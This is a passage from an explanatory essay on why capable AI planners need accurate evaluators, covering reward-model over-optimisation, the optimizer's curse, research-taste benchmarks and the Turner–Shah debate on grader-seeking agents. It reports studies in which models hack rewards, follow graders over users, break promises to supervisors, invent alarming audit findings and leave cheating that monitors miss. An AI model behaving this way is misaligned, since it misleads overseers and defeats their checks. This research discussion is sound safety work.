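| Change in the text's probability after reinforcement learning | 63.5% | 74.8% | 45.8% |
| Average probability of its tokens | 64.2% | 78.7% | 41.7% |
| Probability of its least likely token | 66.2% | 76.0% | 48.6% |
| The model's own estimate that it was right | 67.3% | 76.0% | 47.2% |
| Dopamine neurons | 72.3% | 82.7% | 54.6% |

Replacing the best scorer with random choice, which in effect disables the evaluator, lowered performance by about six points on average. This loss was mild compared with the effect of damaging the value neurons, and the models still solved about two thirds of the problems. They resemble the usual picture of vmPFC patients more closely than the damaged Qwen model does, in that they could still produce good steps but had no reliable way to choose between them.

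Two of the scorers did worse than random choice on average. In the Llama model, picking the continuation with the most probable tokens lowered performance by 4.6 points. This scorer consistently rates predictable text higher, and on some problems the predictable next step may be wrong. If so, the scorer is miscalibrated, and disabling it would help.

The dopamine neurons did well even though their predictions were fairly weak. The correlation between predicted and actual jumps averaged about 0.28 across layers, where 1 would be perfect, although this test used the best layer. A scorer applied repeatedly during a long answer may be useful without being very accurate. The benefit also extended beyond the training problems, as a probe trained on MATH500 raised the Llama model's score on school mathematics from 90.7 per cent with random picks to 94.4 per cent.

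But a separate scorer doesn't always do much better than a simpler method. When the researchers instead had the Llama model write several complete answers and took the most common one, it got 54.2 per cent right, almost as many as with the dopamine neurons. Xu and colleagues don't report how often each scorer picked the better continuation, so their results can't show how accurate an evaluator has to be. To find that out, researchers would need to keep the generator fixed and raise the evaluator's accuracy in known steps.

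### Judging research proposals

Language models have weak evaluators even when nobody has damaged them, at least for some kinds of judgement. One example is judging research proposals. A good proposal can save months of wasted work, but nobody can check its quality by running a test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

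Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored three proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers were strongly confident in, and pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time.

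The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the model was clearly worse than the researchers and perhaps no better than chance. Nearly all the other models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at carrying out long tasks.

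Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with researchers, partly because Fable 5 did better on some kinds of pair.

The type of mistake an evaluator makes also matters. On the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69 per cent of the time. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got only about 4 of the remaining 18 pairs right, fewer than the 9 expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A proposal can answer a question neatly and still have little chance of working. If this explains the low score, the model's evaluator overweights one attribute, and asking it the same question many times and averaging the answers wouldn't help. However, 18 pairs are too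 few to be sure.

For the agent that writes two fixes, an evaluator that is right 60 per cent of the time would give a success rate of about 65 per cent, and one that is right 77 per cent of the time would give about 73 per cent. The real difference between models and researchers could be smaller, because *TASTE* uses only pairs that researchers found easy to separate. *TASTE* also measures agreement with researchers, who may all be wrong about the same proposal. On LessWrong, a reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

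Other tests give conflicting results on which part of research is hard for the models. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This looks like strong generation with weak evaluation, since choosing a question depends on judging what is worth knowing.

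*IdeaTaste* (2026), by contrast, suggests that a better evaluator would not be enough. It compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that researchers in four areas of AI went on to publish. The agents were better at finding the general directions that researchers chose than at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals below the published papers, with the largest gap in chance of success and the smallest in presentation. They gave the lowest marks to AI ideas that no human paper shared, so the agents don't seem to have found good ideas that people had missed. An agent with a better evaluator might have rejected these ideas, but it would still have needed to generate better ones.

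Models may be better at judging experiments than at judging proposals. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the experimental research taste of AI systems with that of human experts, and Hall and Myers mention broader analyses which contend that AI now exceeds a human expert baseline in this kind of taste. The difference may arise because an experimenter can use results to correct a bad choice, while a model in *TASTE* has to judge a proposal from the text alone. But designing experiments also requires ideas, so success at it isn't evidence only of good judgement.

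Everyday users still complain of poor judgement. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, based partly on other users' feedback. The behaviour described is reminiscent of Elliot, who could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort a client's documents.

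### When the task supplies the score

AI agents do much better at research when they don't have to judge the results themselves. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported an experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures in language models, including deception and flattery. Public tests measure these failures, so an agent could propose a training method, try it on a small model, look at the scores and try something else. It also had to keep the model's general ability largely intact.

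The agents' best methods greatly reduced the failures and outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so they did more than raise particular scores.

In this experiment, the tests did most of the evaluation, so an agent with poor judgement could still succeed by proposing many methods and keeping whichever scored best. In *TASTE*, a model has no score and has to predict which proposal people would value. The patient MJ could use his winnings as a score in the betting game, but he had no such score in a restaurant.

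The two AI studies used different models and different tasks, so they don't prove that the supplied scores caused the difference in results. A direct test would be to run the same agents on the same research problem with and without the scores.

Someone also has to choose what the tests measure. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that developers can hand over tasks that have a number to improve, but that people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving and why. Some questions are hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* similarly says that its evaluations are only proxies for how a model would misbehave in the real world, and that the researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive a long period of further training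 on other tasks.

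## Why can better planning make a wrong evaluator more harmful?

An agent can make up for poor judgement by trying many methods and keeping whichever scores best, but only if good methods get the best scores. Considering more plans makes the agent more likely to find an excellent one, but also more likely to find one that its evaluator badly overrates. Which effect matters more depends on the kind of mistakes the evaluator makes.

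### Picking the best of many plans

Suppose an agent thinks of n plans and carries out the one with the highest score. The plans' true worth follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of plans are worth between -1 and 1, and one in 740 is worth more than 3. If the evaluator were perfect, the chosen plan would be worth 1.54 on average with 10 plans, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. This average is written m_n, the expected maximum of n draws from the curve.

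Now suppose the evaluator makes random errors:

$$\text{score} = \text{worth} + \text{error}$$

The errors follow the same bell curve as the plans' worth, but are independent of it. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of n scores therefore averages 1.41 times m_n. Worth and error vary equally, so on average each supplies half of a high score. The expected worth of the chosen plan is

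$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\sqrt{2}\;m_n = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71\,m_n$$

With 10 plans, the highest-scoring plan scores 2.18 on average and is worth 1.09. With 100 plans, it scores 3.55 and is worth 1.77. More search still helps, although the plan the agent picks is worth only half its score.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this disappointment in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *Optimizer's curse*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces their simplest example, in which three options are all worth 0 and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so someone who trusts it expects 0.85 and gets 0. Each option's score is right on average, but the person looks only at the highest. The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values are further apart, because a good option then needs less luck to score highest.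 Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, reported that a simulation error had made some of the original figures wrong, but that this pattern still held.

Their remedy was a Bayesian analysis, which treats a high score as partly luck and lowers it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post whose author co-wrote a similar paper in 2007, notes that both papers took this approach. In the example with random errors, the agent should halve every score. This corrects its expectations but doesn't change its choice, because the plans stay in the same order. The choice can change when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose plan A scores 3 and its error has a variance of 1, while plan B scores 2 and its error has a variance of 0.25. The corrected scores are 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 for A and 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 for B, so the agent should pick B.

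### One bad plan in a thousand

Suppose instead that the evaluator is exactly right about almost every plan, but that on average one plan in 1,000 is a trap, worth -5 and scored +10. Ordinary plans almost never reach 10, so the agent picks a trap whenever there is one on its list. The chance of at least one trap among n plans is 1 - 0.999ⁿ, which makes the expected worth of the chosen plan

$$0.999^n \times m_n \;-\; 5\,(1 - 0.999^n)$$

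With 10 plans, the chance of a trap is 1 per cent, and the expected worth is 0.99 × 1.54 - 0.01 × 5, or about 1.5. With 100 plans, the chance is 9.5 per cent, and the expected worth is about 1.8. With 1,000 plans, the chance is 63 per cent, and the expected worth is 0.37 × 3.24 - 0.63 × 5, or about -2.0.

| Number of plans | Score with random errors | Worth with random errors | Score with rare traps | Worth with rare traps |
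|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.22 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.51 | -1.97 |

Adding plans eventually makes the agent's result worse because the benefit of each extra plan shrinks while the risk stays nearly the same. An eleventh plan raises the expected best by about 0.05. It also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a trap, which would lower the result by about 6.5, so the risk reduces the expected result by less than 0.01. By the 101st plan, the benefit has dropped to about 0.004, less than the expected loss of about 0.0075. The agent does best with about 50 plans, when its expected result is 1.9. With about 470 plans, it does no better than by picking one at random.

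The score doesn't show this, because it rises faster than before between 100 and 1,000 plans as the agent starts finding traps. This is over-optimisation, in which an agent searches or trains so hard against an imperfect evaluator that the score rises while real quality falls.

An ordinary accuracy test would also favour the wrong evaluator. If a developer showed each evaluator pairs of random plans and asked which was better, the one with random errors would be right 75 per cent of the time, and the one with traps 99.8 per cent of the time. The developer would choose the one with traps, which would be slightly better for an agent that considers 100 plans or fewer but disastrous for one that considers 1,000.

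Random errors can't do this kind of damage, because choosing by noisy scores is no worse on average than choosing at random, as with the three savings plans. Traps do harm because the evaluator makes its large errors on bad plans. Averaging nine scores for each of 100 plans would raise the chosen plan's expected worth from 1.77 to 2.38 if the errors were random, but it wouldn't correct a trap's score, which would be +10 all nine times.

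### Measuring the turn in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real reward models behave under this pressure. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as correct. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, then used these to improve a language model's answers.

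They did this in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model wrote n answers and the small reward model picked one. In reinforcement learning, the researchers used the small reward model's scores to train the language model. With both methods, as they optimized more strongly for the small reward model's score, that score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell.

To compare different amounts of pressure, Gao and colleagues measured how far the improved answers had drifted from what the original model would write. For best-of-n, the usual measure of drift, called KL divergence, is

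$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.4 for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of this drift, the true score follows

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce that improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best result would come from choosing among about 150 answers, and a third of the gain would be lost by 60,000 answers. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. They used a slightly different formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(α - β log d).

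Gao and colleagues point out that if the reward model's score were just true worth plus independent, bell-curve errors, true worth would always rise with the score. In the experiment, true worth eventually fell, so either the errors follow a different distribution, with more very large ones, or some of them are related to the answers' quality, as in the trap example. The experiment does not show which. The average true score declined smoothly, so the experiment does not show sudden disasters.

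More data and larger reward models both improved the results. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed hardly better than chance.

One result counts against the simple view that better planners do more harm. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the same reward model. The larger model wrote better answers and improved less from optimization, but its true score peaked after almost the same amount of drift from the original model, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was about the same. In this experiment, harm came from more search against the evaluator rather than from a more capable model. But these were GPT-3 series models answering single prompts, so the result may not apply to agents that can work out what their evaluator rewards.

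Getting rid of the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem, because a model that contains its own evaluator can still learn the evaluator's mistakes. Some methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also describes these methods well. One of the errors involved is a preference for longer answers. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

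### How much search can an evaluator support?

Developers often limit how far training can move a model from its original version. Gao and colleagues found that, in their experiment, penalizing this drift worked like stopping training early. The penalty did not give a better true score for the same amount of drift, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Developers therefore still have to choose the right limit, which depends on how good the evaluator is.

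Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit should depend on the amount of training data. They imagine answers whose true worth follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and an evaluator that has learned from M comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that

$$\text{gain} \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

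where K is the drift and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a particular prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Suppose σ is 1, p is 0.01 and M is 300,000. The second term is then about 8.7, so the gain can't exceed about 4.2 however far the model drifts. Ten times as much data would raise this ceiling only to about 4.7. If a developer allows too little drift, some of the data is wasted. Allowing too much risks over-optimisation, although the formula doesn't predict how far the true score would fall.

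Their experiment resembled Gao and colleagues', but used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had them choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Each reward model's maximum gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, as predicted. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact shape of the curve. The pattern also held when noise in the judge's choices reversed about a third of the comparisons.

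In both experiments, the researchers found the peak by looking at the true score. A company that relies on human judgement would have to keep collecting new ratings to know when to stop.

### Correcting the evaluator

Another remedy is to use several evaluators and trust a plan only if all of them score it highly. In the trap example, suppose a second evaluator correctly scores the trap at -5, and the agent uses the lower of the two scores. It never picks the trap, and its expected result with 1,000 plans is 3.2 instead of -2.0. But if both evaluators learned from the same ratings, they may make the same mistake, in which case the trap's lower score is still +10. Aouad and colleagues list several studies in which combining reward models, or scoring uncertain answers pessimistically, reduced over-optimisation. According to the title of one of these studies, such ensembles "mitigate but do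 not eliminate reward hacking".

Developers can also retrain the evaluator on its own mistakes. The most useful plans to check are the ones the agent picks. If people checked 100 random plans, they would probably find no traps, but if they checked the winners of 100 searches through 1,000 plans, they would find about 63. Suppose that retraining on these removes nine in ten traps. The agent's expected result from a search through 1,000 plans is then about 2.5. But the retrained evaluator may not be good enough for a better planner. If the agent later becomes able to search through 10,000 plans, its expected result drops to -1.7.

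Changing the question the evaluator answers may help. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. At first they rewarded it either for how worrying its findings were or for finding a behaviour they had planted, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and added models with nothing to find. With these changes, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and very rarely raised false alarms.

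A monitor that penalises cheating is itself an evaluator, and the model being trained can find its mistakes. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns that a monitor which works at the start of training may miss the cheating that remains at the end, because the penalties leave only the kinds it can't detect. The paper's method instead directs whatever the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. Deleting them also removed cheating that the monitor had missed, but so far the researchers have tried the method only with small models and simple monitors.

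### Planners that learn what their grader wants

In the trap example, the agent finds traps only by chance. An agent that could predict its evaluator's scores might find them much faster. Suppose one in 50 of its plans is a trap, instead of one in 1,000. With 50 plans, which used to be the best number, its expected result is now -2.4. The agent considers the same number of plans as before, but the evaluator misjudges more of them.

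Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it works out what its grader would reward and acts accordingly. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. In a well-known example, a simple AI with no concept of reward steered a boat in circles to collect points. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might decide not to cheat on a programming task because it expects a grader to notice, but it would cheat if it thought nobody was checking.

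A reward-seeking model and an honest one therefore look the same as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart by giving models false beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned, for example, that graders prefer double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy tends to use the style it believes graders prefer, the model is following the grader. The researchers used training instead of putting these claims in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved a prompt or recognised a test.

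They applied this method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that left out its safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law at later stages. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two. The model's preferences changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't one of the parties.

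Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using that tool. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
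|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A developer who tested it only in that situation would conclude that training had made it more trustworthy. In a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, the late model's behaviour again depended much more than the early model's on what it thought the grader wanted.

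*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives an example that needed no false beliefs. When a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but stray text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

This is good evidence about one training run, but other runs may differ. The tasks were mostly short, and Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo may not have become reward-seeking, or the false beliefs may not have influenced it enough. Either way, the result is a reason to doubt Meinke's view that today's models are reward-seeking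 fairly generally.

### Why varied training might encourage this

Training on many kinds of task should discourage narrow tricks, since a trick that fools one grader usually fails with another. But working out what the grader rewards is useful in every task. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments like this one. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking that starts out very rare can take over if the training is varied enough.

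Suppose, for example, that each round of training makes every strategy that works in that round 2 per cent stronger, and that reward-seeking starts out a million times weaker than the specific habit that solves each task. After 1,000 rounds on a single task, both have grown by the same factor, so the habit is still a million times stronger. If the 1,000 rounds are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each habit is strengthened in only ten rounds and grows by 22 per cent. Reward-seeking works on every task, so it is strengthened in all 1,000 rounds and grows about 400 million times, which is enough to overtake the habits.

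However, trying to do what the user intended is also useful in every task, so varied training would strengthen it just as much, as long as the graders reward what users intend. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where graders reward something else, because a model that follows the grader then scores higher than one that follows the user. So the argument that varied training causes reward-seeking also depends on the graders' mistakes, and better graders would weaken that argument.

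### Where the patients fit

The patients with vmPFC damage resemble the agent with random errors more than the one with traps. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the patients' preferences were less consistent from one choice to the next than healthy people's, but the patients still tended to choose what they liked. An agent with an evaluator like this gains less from each extra plan, but extra plans don't turn a good result into a terrible one.

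Some of the patients' errors had a consistent direction. In the Iowa Gambling Task, they seemed slow to lower their estimates of decks that had paid well at first. But the researchers had designed those decks to look better than they were, and the patients had only four decks to choose from. Nothing in these studies suggests that the patients, when planning, searched for options that their evaluators would overrate. If anything, they seem to have looked less far ahead than other people in the board game.

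Elliot's last business venture comes closest to a trap, since he put all his savings into a plan that his friends could see was bad. But there is no sign that he found the plan by searching through hundreds of alternatives. He did search at length when he chose a restaurant, but he lost only hours of his time.

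## Should an AI planner aim at its evaluator's approval?

When Elliot compared restaurants, he wanted a good dinner, not a high rating from his own judgement. Some proposed AI agents would want the rating. One part of such an agent, the planner, would think up plans, and an evaluator, or grader, would score them. The planner's only goal would be the highest score it could get. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued against this design in four steps:

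1. If an agent's only goal is a high grade, its choices depend on the grade, not on whatever the grade should measure.
2. Any grader that people can build will overrate some of the plans that a capable agent could think of.
3. Overrated plans can score higher than honest ones, so a strong planner that looks for the highest grade will find them.
4. The grader then has to resist a planner that keeps looking for its mistakes, so two parts of one agent work against each other.

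Charles Foster, who defended Turner's view in the online discussion, explained the first step with a video game. Suppose an agent learns to reach a coin that is always near the right-hand end of the level. It may be heading for the coin or for the right-hand corner, and nobody can tell which until somebody moves the coin. An agent that aims at diamonds and one that aims at a grader's estimate of diamonds also behave alike until the estimate is wrong, just as an honest model and a reward-seeking one do.

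Turner gives the example of a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him want to work hard, or make him want to do whatever she would rate as working hard. In either case, he would study at first. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep her son near the teacher. A son who wants high ratings would notice this and study a little less. If he became far more intelligent than she is, he might discover that some strange scribbles on a blackboard would make her give a rating of 10 million instead of her usual 8 or 9. A son who wants to work hard would have no reason to use the scribbles.

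The son chooses by imagining how his mother would rate each plan, so the scribbles on the blackboard only have to get a high rating from the mother he imagines, and his real mother never has to see them. Turner's argument therefore applies even if the agent never breaks into its grader's computer or threatens the people who give the grades.

The second step is the hardest to establish. An agent with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps has 100 billion billion plans to choose from, and the grader must not overrate any of them so much that the agent chooses it over a better one. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train a grader secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter. These figures are personal estimates. The experiments on over-optimisation give the argument some support, though quality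 fell gradually in them and the larger language model did not go wrong any sooner. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that a grader only has to be good enough that this particular planner can't exploit its errors.

On the fourth step, Turner compares the design to a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast. Wei Dai replied that charitable funders already work in much this way. They read many proposals written to win their approval, and they respond by checking more carefully rather than giving up. Turner answered that designers can choose what a planner aims at, unlike funders with their applicants, which is a good answer if designers really do have that choice.

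### Using a grade and wanting a grade

Turner doesn't object to agents evaluating their plans. Suppose a woman thinks of five ways to spend the day with her brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. She uses her ratings to choose, but her goal is to have fun. If her only goal were to find the plan she would rate as most fun, she would accept one she was fooled into rating highly, even if the day turned out dull.

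Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, makes a similar distinction. People do what seems good to them, almost by definition. A hedonist also thinks about how to make things seem good, and does whatever achieves that. Only the hedonist is like the agent Turner warns about. Turner read this and found nothing to disagree with.

In Turner's alternative, the agent acts on its values directly. He thinks of a value as a large collection of influences on choice. Someone who values sweets might reach for one on seeing it, plan a trip to the shop when hungry, and salivate on hearing the word. If the person stopped salivating at the word, they would still like sweets. These habits guide the search for plans, but no part of the person searches for the plans that would trigger the habits most strongly. Turner adds that an agent able to reflect on its own thinking would try not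 to fool itself, because if it wanted diamonds, fooling itself would leave it with fewer of them.

He also sketched such an agent in code. It starts with an empty plan and generates five possible changes. It keeps the first one it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until it can't find an improvement. Shah couldn't see why this didn't count as optimising a grade, since the only purpose of each change is to raise the agent's own estimate of diamonds. He did accept one difference in behaviour. The agent would reject a plan to study its estimator for weaknesses, because studying the estimator makes no diamonds.

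This advantage is real but limited. The agent no longer looks for its estimator's mistakes on purpose, but it can still come across them by accident. This becomes more likely as it considers more plans, as in the example with one bad plan in a thousand.

### Values can go wrong too

Shah's main reply was that somebody still has to give the agent the right values. Suppose engineers reward an agent for making diamonds, but once mistakenly reward it for putting a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. The agent may come to value pictures of diamonds. Or it may learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, and later fill the world with clear quartz. In both cases the engineers fail to get diamonds even though the agent isn't trying to fool anyone.

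Byrnes similarly argued that a programmer's idea of a diamond can differ from the agent's, just as it can differ from the grader's. What looks like cheating to the programmer would then look to the agent like a clever new way to make diamonds. The conflict is still there, but we notice it less because the description no longer mentions the programmer.

Foster answered that a grade-seeking agent needs both a grader that the planner can't fool and a planner that aims at the grader's scores, while an agent with direct values only needs to aim at diamonds. Shah accepted this but thought both requirements came from one deeper problem, which is how to judge an agent's plans accurately. People who can't do this will reward the wrong behaviour in training and instil the wrong values, while people who can already have a good grader. Foster put more weight on understanding the agent's reasons than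 on judging its plans, though Shah counted that as a way of judging plans. Foster still found direct values more promising on balance, but agreed that this wasn't obvious.

Both designs seem to need accurate oversight, but perhaps not equally accurate. Shah himself raised the possibility that an 80 per cent solution would be enough to instil values, while a grader would need to be more than 99 per cent of the way there. Suppose engineers reward an agent 10,000 times in training and make 100 mistakes. If the mistakes have nothing in common, the other 9,900 rewards will probably outweigh them, whereas a grade-seeking agent could find one mistake in its grader and exploit it every time. Instilling values directly protects less well against systematic mistakes. If all 100 mistaken rewards are for pictures of diamonds, the agent may learn to value pictures as well.

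Values may also change after training. Turner's agent doesn't need a grader that keeps up with it as it becomes more intelligent, which looks like a large advantage. Shah compared such an agent to people given the power to edit their own brains, and suspected that several of them would destroy themselves through carelessness. An agent would need to be cautious about changing itself, and he saw no reason caution would be easier to instil in an agent with direct values than in a grader.

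### Can a careful grader refuse to be fooled?

Dai said that if he had 5,000 years to grade a plan, he would spend the first 4,999 improving himself and his AI helpers. If he still wasn't sure he could judge the plan safely, he would return an error without looking at it. Shah suggested giving the grader more information, such as the planner's reasoning. A grader that sees only a finished plan to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond may have no idea what the DNA is for, and seeing the reasoning would give it a better chance of finding out. The grader could also reject any plan that would make the planner much more intelligent without improving the grader.

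Turner replied to Dai that any procedure that wasn't perfectly reliable would still get hacked. This is too strong if the planner can't find the remaining errors, but caution alone doesn't solve the problem either. A grader can reject a search for plans that fool it only if it judges the search while the search is still running, not just the final plan.

A grader could instead judge each step as the agent takes it. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an early version of this idea by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. An agent called Arthur always takes the action that its overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly. Arthur might make billions of small decisions a second, each based on what Hugh would say after thinking it through, perhaps with powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Arthur could also help Hugh become a better overseer. Hugh would also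 rate any decision to look for weaknesses in his judgement, presumably badly.

Turner includes this idea among the schemes he wants researchers to give up. If Arthur has only a few simple actions to choose from, Turner expects actions that fool Hugh to cause little trouble, though he thinks the approach has other problems. But if one action can be a three-paragraph message in English, he expects some messages to fool Hugh and a smart Arthur to find them. Hugh might also approve a thousand small, harmless-looking steps without seeing where they lead.

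Byrnes returned to the idea in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). Such agents are appealing because their supervisors wouldn't want them to lie, so they wouldn't. Christiano hoped to build them using iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which Byrnes doubts would work well. People also care about approval, which might suggest that such agents could be built another way. But a commenter objected that people may face the same "alignment tax", the disadvantage that comes with making an agent safe, that Byrnes had described for AI. If so, the human example doesn't prove that the problem can be solved.

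### Where do the few plans come from?

An agent that considers three plans has far fewer chances to find an overrated one than an agent that considers every possible plan. Turner says he usually considers three plans at most, and that most of the work goes into thinking of them. Shah replied that a short list isn't safe in itself, because it matters how the agent produced it.

Limiting a planner to a short list of three plans helps only if it hasn't already learned what raises the grader's score. The late version of o3 seemed to have learned this. If training has rewarded a planner a million times for plans with high scores, it has already searched for such plans, and the first one it thinks of may be one that the grader overrates. Three random plans would be harmless but useless. If the planner instead learned from plans that had worked well in the past, its three suggestions should resemble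 those.

Dai's counterexample was people, who consider few plans and have values of their own, yet often fall for scams and join cults. Turner blamed this mostly on other people, who shape ideas to win followers. But Dai thought many strange religions and ideologies came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions. He added that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search through as many ideas as a society does, and so would come across as many dangerous ones.

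Dai also worried that a developer who gives up wide search may lose to a competitor who doesn't. Turner expected the opposite, because an agent that examines every plan must spend effort guarding against its own worst plans. Neither had measurements to settle this. Dai's examples show that an agent with direct values can still be dangerous, but not that it is as dangerous as one that looks for its grader's mistakes.

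### Byrnes's model of the brain

Byrnes has proposed a model of the brain with a separate planner and evaluators, and Byrnes published a new version of it in January 2026. It has three main parts:

| Part | Rough location | What it does | How it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought Generator | Cortex | Produces thoughts, including plans | By predicting the senses, and by repeating thoughts that turn out to rate well |
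| Thought Assessors | Mostly the striatum and related areas | Predict how the Steering Subsystem will respond to a thought | By comparing each prediction with the actual response |
| Steering Subsystem | Hypothalamus and brainstem | Decides whether a thought is good or bad, and sets off bodily reactions | Hardly at all, because genes fix most of it |

Suppose a woman thinks about going to the gym. Her Thought Assessors produce a scorecard for the thought. One predicts tiredness, another predicts company, and one predicts valence, which is how good or bad the thought is overall. Her Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with other information, such as hunger and pain, to evaluate the thought. If the evaluation is good, the thought stays and she starts looking for her shoes. Otherwise another thought replaces it, perhaps about going to a café. Byrnes thinks the brain has to compare such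 plans one at a time, because each involves much of the cortex.

The Steering Subsystem can use the predicted valence or override it. For instance, an animal may have learned to expect something unpleasant when a very salty taste is coming. If its body is short of salt, the Steering Subsystem can assign a positive valence to the same prediction.

The scorecard could also let simple, inherited drives respond to complicated ideas. The Asterisk article on Byrnes's work gives the example of a scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague they admire. The hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist, but an assessor could learn which thoughts tend to come before a shame reaction. The scientist could then feel ashamed just from thinking about the mistake.

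Byrnes argues that the brain needs separate learners for producing thoughts and assessing them. In symbols, if t is a thought, V is its estimated worth, w stands for the adjustable connections behind the estimate, and r is the verdict that eventually follows, then

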